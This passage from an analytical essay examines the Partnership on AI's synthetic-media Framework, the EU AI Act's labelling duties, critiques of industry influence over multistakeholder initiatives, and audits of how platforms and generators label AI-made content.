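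But a legal benefit doesn't always persuade companies. PAI had said that Meta was staying out of "a similar effort", probably the AI Act's separate code for general-purpose models. Euronews (2025) reported that Meta had refused to sign that code because it thought the code restricted innovation. In July 2026 Meta agreed to sign the transparency code. Reinisch (2026), in *Meta is Signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice*, connected the decision to the labelling approach Meta had announced in February 2024. Meta had already built much of what it needed, which presumably made signing easier. If so, early voluntary work helped prepare the company for regulation, even if it didn't shape the regulation.

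Article 50 has applied since 2 August 2026. The Commission's guidance gave AI systems already on the market until 2 December to comply. In June, Tech Policy Press reported that this extension still depended on the adoption of the Omnibus, a package of changes to EU digital law. Both dates have now passed, so Article 50 applies to old and new systems whether or not the extension took effect.

Voluntary codes can also become law. Garina cites the EU's code on disinformation, which began as voluntary and is now part of the Digital Services Act's framework. The Commission's AI Office will review the transparency code at least every two years, and WITNESS wants the next version to make records of origin mandatory. That might require amending the AI Act, since the experts made measures that went beyond the Act voluntary.

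The Framework still covers things that Article 50 doesn't, such as the consent of the people depicted and the conduct of hobbyists. Santos and Castellanos (2026) point out in *EU AI Act Transparency Rules Are Now In Effect* that the exemption for personal, non-professional use leaves out many of the privately made deepfakes that do the most harm. PAI's guidance for creators covers these cases, but someone who makes a fake to humiliate a classmate won't consult it.

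### Laws that rely on labels

Leibowicz thinks a law can require the wrong kind of disclosure. In her 2024 article, she warned policymakers against using "AI or not" as the test of what needs a label. Her example was a deepfake of President Biden cursing, presented as a PBS broadcast. A version in which AI had generated only one word, a profanity, would still mislead people about him, whereas a photograph with an AI-extended background may not mislead anyone.

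She understood why lawmakers like such labels. A label that describes how someone made a video doesn't require a platform to decide whether the video is true, and some research suggests that these labels help viewers. But they can also make people doubt real footage. At the March 2024 workshop with NIST, some industry participants said that most of the labels they had tested did more harm than good. Leibowicz wanted companies to publish more of this research. She thought "voluntary commitments are not enough" to achieve this, and asked for policies to support regular sharing of results. She also suggested looking at systems like X's Community Notes, where users write the context and X shows it if raters from different political sides agree.

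Her warning applies to only part of Article 50. The deepfake duty covers content that would falsely appear authentic or truthful, so it already takes deception into account. The marking duty is much closer to "AI or not". In July 2026 the Commission adopted guidelines that exempt "standard editing" but not a "substantial semantic alteration", which might spare photographers like those who complained to Meta. Santos and Castellanos object that applying this distinction requires a subjective judgment in each case. They're right, but Leibowicz's own test has the same problem. She wants labels to reflect whether an edit changes the meaning or deceives people, and in the 2024 interview she admitted that this is "really hard to define".

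### Coordination led by regulators

Friedl's deeper objection is that Article 50 treats detection as a technical problem that providers can fix. He thinks a useful answer depends on the context and also needs platforms, researchers, public authorities and charities. The same detection dilemma leads him to criticize the Code for opening most detectors to everyone. He proposes a permanent forum, led by a regulator, that would oblige these groups to work together and regularly revisit decisions such as who gets access to a detector.

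A regulator's forum would have a clear advantage over PAI, because the regulator could compel a reluctant company to attend. But participants would probably be less candid. An engineer may tell a journalist at a PAI workshop that the company's labels are backfiring, but would probably ask a lawyer before telling an official who can fine the company. The forum would also have to stay within the regulator's legal powers, as the Code's drafters did.

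A regulator also couldn't have run such a forum under the AI Act in 2019, when PAI began its work, because the Act didn't exist yet. Friedl's proposal makes more sense as a later stage than as a replacement for early coalitions. In a small step towards it, the European Commission planned to launch two task forces in September 2026, which the Code's signatories could choose to join.

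## The charge that such partnerships serve industry

Companies may speak more freely at PAI than in front of a regulator partly because PAI has little power over them. Critics see that lack of power as the problem. They accuse such partnerships of "ethics washing", in which companies use talk of responsibility to avoid legal limits, and of encouraging regulatory capture, in which rules come to serve the industry they are meant to restrain. The charge combines four claims, any of which could be true without the others: company money shapes the agenda, the need for consensus removes strong positions such as bans, voluntary rules delay binding ones, and members don't change their behavior.

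Only some of the criticism is about PAI itself, and most of that comes from Access Now, a digital rights group that resigned from PAI, and from a researcher whose lab was a member. The broadest review of multistakeholder initiatives didn't examine PAI, and the best measurements of company conduct mostly concern promises PAI didn't write.

### Access Now and the ban on facial recognition

Access Now left PAI in October 2020, after about a year. In its resignation letter, it complained of an "increasingly smaller role for civil society". It hadn't seen PAI change the attitudes of member companies or get them to consult civil society systematically. It also thought the partners disagreed so radically that PAI's publications were of little use to an organization with strong positions of its own. Access Now wanted human rights impact assessments, "red lines", and an outright ban on facial recognition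 and other biometric technologies that enable mass surveillance. It said it had learned from its peers at PAI and still supported dialogue, but that the pandemic and that year's reckoning over racial justice had made the matter more urgent.

PAI had published an educational resource on facial recognition earlier that year, but took no position on whether anyone should use the technology. According to VentureBeat (2020), the ACLU, Amnesty International and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, all PAI members, had led or supported bans. Amazon and Microsoft, also members, were among the best-known vendors, so all five were unlikely to agree on a recommendation.

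Terah Lyons, then PAI's executive director, told VentureBeat that PAI decided case by case where it could have the most impact and wasn't always in the best position to take a stance. She said that changing industry practice takes time and that PAI had only been running programs for two years. As an example of progress, she said Facebook and Microsoft had taken part in the Deepfake Detection Challenge, which isn't a very good example because the Challenge was Facebook's own competition. She also cited PAI's work on fairness but declined to name the companies involved.

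On facial recognition, the critics are right about consensus. MSI Integrity's *Not Fit-for-Purpose* (2020), a review of 40 multistakeholder initiatives, explains how this happens. Civil society groups usually need a majority or a consensus to pass a reform, so companies that prefer the status quo can block it simply by withholding agreement. The groups also have less money and often disagree among themselves.

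How much this counts against PAI depends on the subject. A group that wants a ban is better off campaigning for it elsewhere, as Access Now did, though the ACLU wanted the same ban and stayed, and has a seat on PAI's board. Synthetic media is a better subject for a coalition, because journalists and human rights workers both use and fear it, and few of PAI's participants wanted to ban it.

### Company money

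Rodrigo Ochigame worked for 14 months in an AI ethics group at the MIT Media Lab, a PAI member, and described the experience in *The Invention of "Ethical AI"* (The Intercept, 2019). In November 2018, PAI's staff asked academic members to contribute to a statement on a California bail reform that expanded the use of risk assessment, software that helps courts decide whom to jail before trial. Ochigame and several colleagues had concluded from their own research that courts shouldn't adopt these tools. PAI's draft instead set minimum requirements for using them responsibly, such as training for users and checks for biased data. Ochigame's group urged the lab's director, Joichi Ito, to quit PAI. Ito kept the lab in PAI, but complained to a hedge fund chairman that "they water down stuff we try to say".

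After the criticism, PAI's staff added that many experts think nobody should be detained on the basis of a risk score alone, without an individual hearing. Ochigame calls this a "meek concession" and says it was easy to make because none of the major companies in PAI sold risk assessment tools. VentureBeat later described PAI as opposing the use of algorithms in pretrial risk assessment, which is a much stronger position. On either account, PAI was more willing to criticize a product its big corporate members didn't sell than facial recognition, which several of them sold.

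This is what one would expect if money shaped the agenda. Similarly, in October 2020, a week after a congressional subcommittee had concluded that Amazon, Apple, Facebook and Google were monopolies, Lyons said PAI had produced no research on AI's role in concentrating power in technology companies. PAI did have a project on sharing wealth and power more equally. But these are only a few subjects, and disagreement among partners could have kept PAI quiet without any donor applying pressure. Outsiders had little chance of learning the reason, because PAI rarely revealed which members had contributed to a policy paper.

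Leibowicz replies that most of PAI's partners have always been civil society organizations, many of which want to work with industry. She says that PAI's main corporate funding is not earmarked, so donors can't unduly influence its agenda or particular programs. She also considers tension over industry's role typical of multistakeholder initiatives, and thinks it makes PAI a richer subject for research.

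The number of civil society partners doesn't show how often they prevail over a company. Still, one of Ochigame's colleagues overstated the case in writing that no non-profit "has any power in PAI", since non-profits hold half the board seats. The rule on earmarking makes it harder for a company to buy a favorable project, but PAI still depends on companies for about half its revenue. The tension is typical of such initiatives, but that isn't much of a defense, because MSI Integrity also found it typical and counted it as a reason they fail.

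A civil society participant told Leibowicz more candidly that "PAI is ultimately financially interested in Facebook being happy", but added that there was enough distance between the two and that PAI knew it would lose its purpose if it "carries too much water for industry". Leibowicz presents this as support for PAI's independence. It's better evidence that PAI is under pressure both to keep companies happy and to stay credible, and the two pressures aren't equally strong. When Access Now left, PAI defended its silence on facial recognition, and it has since grown to more than 140 partners, so one departure evidently did it little harm. Ochigame wanted academic and non-profit members to quit publicly and form their own alliance, which would have been a more serious threat. PAI's need for credibility probably stops it from lobbying openly for companies, but it can still avoid subjects that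 would upset them.

### Leibowicz's study of her own projects

The remark about Facebook comes from a study by Leibowicz, who works at PAI and led both of the projects she examined. This is the study's main weakness, and it could have affected the results at several stages. Leibowicz drew the interview questions from her own reflections on the projects, had professional relationships with many of the interviewees, and coded the transcripts herself. An advocate who hopes for another invitation from PAI may soften a criticism when talking to the head of its media program. Access Now took part in neither project, so it wasn't among the organizations from which she recruited PAI participants. She cites its resignation only to show that some people were frustrated with PAI's "proximity to industry", although Access Now's complaint that the companies hadn't changed is more damaging.

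She is open about much of this. She acknowledges that readers may suspect her of asking easy questions, and that the study would have failed if it read like "an impact story" to market PAI. She responds that her closeness to the projects gave her more detail to analyze and criticize, that people seemed more forthright with a fellow practitioner, and that she added interviewees from outside her professional circle. Oxford's research ethics committee also approved her statement about her position.

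The defense is partly convincing. People did say harsh things to her, and she published them. An outsider might never have heard the remark about Facebook. But an ethics committee's approval doesn't establish that an analysis is unbiased. She also calls PAI "a neutral third-party nonprofit" when explaining why people were frank with her, though its neutrality is what the critics dispute. Having someone with no connection to PAI code the same transcripts would have helped. Her position matters more for her conclusion that the projects "had impact" than for the quotations, because most of the people she asked about the projects had helped carry them out.

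### Delaying the law

In the Intercept essay, Ochigame distinguishes three possibilities for a technology: no legal regulation, moderate regulation that requires technical adjustments without hurting profits much, and restrictive regulation that curbs or bans its use. Ochigame argues that technology companies support the first two and use "ethical AI" to avoid the third. In 2019, four US cities banned facial recognition, while Microsoft lobbied in Washington state for a milder law with requirements such as tests for bias. Ochigame argues that big companies may even prefer a mild law to none, because they can pay for compliance specialists more easily than smaller companies can.

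This is awkward for Leibowicz, who wants voluntary guidance to inform legislation. If a coalition proposes only what companies will accept, and legislators copy those proposals, she could count the result as a success while Ochigame could call it capture. Labels on AI-made content fit the description of technical adjustments well. They seem a reasonable remedy for a technology with many harmless uses, though they do little for someone who appears in a fake sexual image. PAI has at least asked for more than some companies wanted. It pressed for stronger marking in the EU's Code of Practice while Google was complaining that the drafts went beyond the law.

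Delay is harder to establish, because nobody knows when legislators would otherwise have acted. The four cities passed their bans while PAI was at work, and the EU proposed its AI Act in 2021 even though companies had already published many ethical principles. But governments do treat multistakeholder initiatives as part of their policy. MSI Integrity found references to them in at least 16 of 23 national plans on business and human rights. A government could point to such an initiative instead of passing a law, though these references don't show that any government has postponed one.

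MSI Integrity's 40 initiatives all set international standards, mostly in farming, forestry, mining, energy and consumer goods. Only one, the Global Network Initiative, was specific to technology. The review took ten years and included interviews with hundreds of people. Among its findings:

- Of the initiatives that disclosed who sat on their main decision-making body, 98% included both industry and civil society, but only 13% included the people affected.
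- Almost a third had no grievance mechanism, and only seven of the 27 that had one disclosed the outcomes of specific complaints.
- Of the 20 oldest, only five had directly measured their effects on the people they were supposed to protect in the previous five years.

MSI Integrity concluded that the "grand experiment" had failed to protect human rights and that governments needed to regulate. It still thought such initiatives useful for learning, building trust and experimenting, and potentially for creating norms and reforming policy. This is close to Leibowicz's own view. But MSI Integrity also warned that an initiative that leaves out the people affected may promote only norms that suit profits. The same concern could be raised about PAI and victims of deepfakes.

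Bennett Freeman, a co-founder of the Global Network Initiative, answered the review on a blog run by Harvard Law School's Human Rights Clinic and MSI Integrity. Freeman wrote that the founders of such bodies meant to supplement governments that couldn't or wouldn't act, not to replace them. The founders' intentions don't show whether governments used these bodies as an excuse to wait. Like Leibowicz, Freeman has an interest in defending them, but admitted that they had serious flaws and that it was hard to demonstrate even a correlation between commitments and outcomes.

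### Whether companies keep their promises

In February 2024, 27 companies signed an accord against deceptive AI content in elections. A year later, the Brennan Center's *Tech Companies Pledged to Protect Elections from AI* (2025) compared the companies' own reports with the accord's eight commitments. The companies had three chances to report: a senator's letter, the accord's website and a request from the Brennan Center, which 12 of them answered. On average, they addressed 66.4% of the commitments in their reports, though they may have kept fewer. Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and TikTok, all supporters of PAI's Framework, were among the six that responded every time. The accord is poor evidence against multistakeholder work because it didn't include civil society groups. The Brennan Center considered their absence a flaw, along with the lack of independent audits.

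Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored 16 companies on their promises to the US government. They divided eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and gave a point only if a company's public documents up to the end of 2024 showed it had done what it promised. The average score was 53%. Five of the companies are Framework supporters: OpenAI scored 83.3%, Google 76.7%, Microsoft 73.3%, Meta 66.7% and Adobe 36.7%. These five averaged about 67%, and the other 11 about 46%.

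PAI probably can't take much credit for this difference. The six highest scores belong to the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association. They include Anthropic, which scored 80% without being a PAI partner, but not Adobe. Apple came last with 13.3%, although the chair of PAI's board was from Apple at the time. Apple had less time than the others because it signed the commitments in July 2024, ten to twelve months after them, but the chair's position evidently didn't make it more forthcoming.

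The companies did best on the watermarking and provenance commitment, where the eight that made audio or visual models averaged 83.9%. But Wang and colleagues scored what companies disclosed, and companies have done worse in tests of what users see. In October 2025, the investigative publication Indicator reported that it had posted 516 AI-generated images and videos on five platforms, which labelled only 169 of them, about a third. Google and Meta regularly failed to label content from their own generators.

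Indicator repeated the test in March 2026 with more than 200 images and videos, and every platform except Instagram had improved. In September, Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues uploaded 17 files made with ten AI tools to four platforms, and 36 of the 59 uploads got a label (*Drowning in AI Slop*, 2026).

| Platform | Owner supports the Framework? | Labelled, March 2026 (Indicator) | Labelled, September 2026 (Rijsbosch and colleagues) |
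|---|---|---|---|
| Instagram | Yes (Meta) | 14% | 82% |
| LinkedIn | Yes (Microsoft) | 67% | Not tested |
| Pinterest | No | 67% | Not tested |
| TikTok | Yes | About a third | 59% |
| X | No | Not tested | 41% |
| YouTube | Yes (Google) | About half | 63% |

The supporters' platforms didn't do consistently better than the others. Pinterest shared first place in March, and X came last in September. Instagram's rise is striking, even though the two tests used different files and the second was small. But it came more than three years after PAI launched the Framework and around the time new labelling laws took effect in the EU and California, so the Framework is unlikely to be the main reason.

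Some of the failures were coordination problems. After the March test, IPTC, a standards body for the news industry, explained that Instagram seemed to read one kind of metadata and LinkedIn another, while OpenAI and Google used different versions of the same standard. A coalition ought to be good at solving this sort of problem, and all of these companies or their owners were Framework supporters. Platforms also remove provenance data. In a Washington Post test recorded by the AI Incident Database, eight platforms all stripped it from a video made with OpenAI's Sora, and only YouTube gave viewers any indication of the video's origin.

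Leibowicz told Indicator that its first audit "proves we need rigorous verification" and that companies shouldn't use complexity "as a shield for inaction". These comments are hard to reconcile with the crudest version of the capture charge, since four of the five platforms belonged to Framework supporters. She was also, in effect, asking for verification that PAI wasn't providing, since it doesn't audit supporters.

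The results are worse for content that could do serious harm. Rijsbosch and colleagues examined 400 posts found with search terms such as "war" and "flood", and identified 43 as deepfakes. Only 14 had a platform label. The sample is small, and creators who want to deceive people can remove the marks that platforms look for. It's also hard to tell whether a platform has broken its promise in these cases, because the Framework asks distributors to disclose only what they can "confidently detect".

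Companies' own labelling totals don't help much. TikTok told EU regulators that it had labelled more than 4 million AI-generated videos in a year. Yet in the audit *AI-Generated Algorithmic Virality* (2025), creators had applied all but one of the labels on TikTok's AI videos. By September 2026, creators accounted for only 37% of the AI labels that Rijsbosch and colleagues found there, so TikTok does seem to be applying more of them itself.

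Image generators' practices are similarly mixed. Rijsbosch, van Dijck and Kollnig (2025), in *Adoption of Watermarking Measures for AI-Generated content*, tested 50 generators and found machine-readable marks in the output of 19. Only four automatically put a visible label on the image, or nine counting labels that were optional or that users could pay to remove. The tools from Framework supporters OpenAI, Adobe, Google and Microsoft all used machine-readable marks, but only Adobe's added a visible label. Midjourney and xAI, which aren't supporters, also used machine-readable marks. The most likely explanation is that hidden marks are little burden to a company and don't annoy its customers as visible labels do.

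Legal duties didn't immediately produce full compliance either. In August 2026, after the EU and California rules had taken effect, Indicator and WITNESS looked for the public detectors that certain companies now have to provide. Seven of the 13 companies they examined didn't appear to have one. Seven of the 13 were Framework supporters, so at least one supporter appeared to lack one. Only one company's detector recognized all the test images from its own generator.
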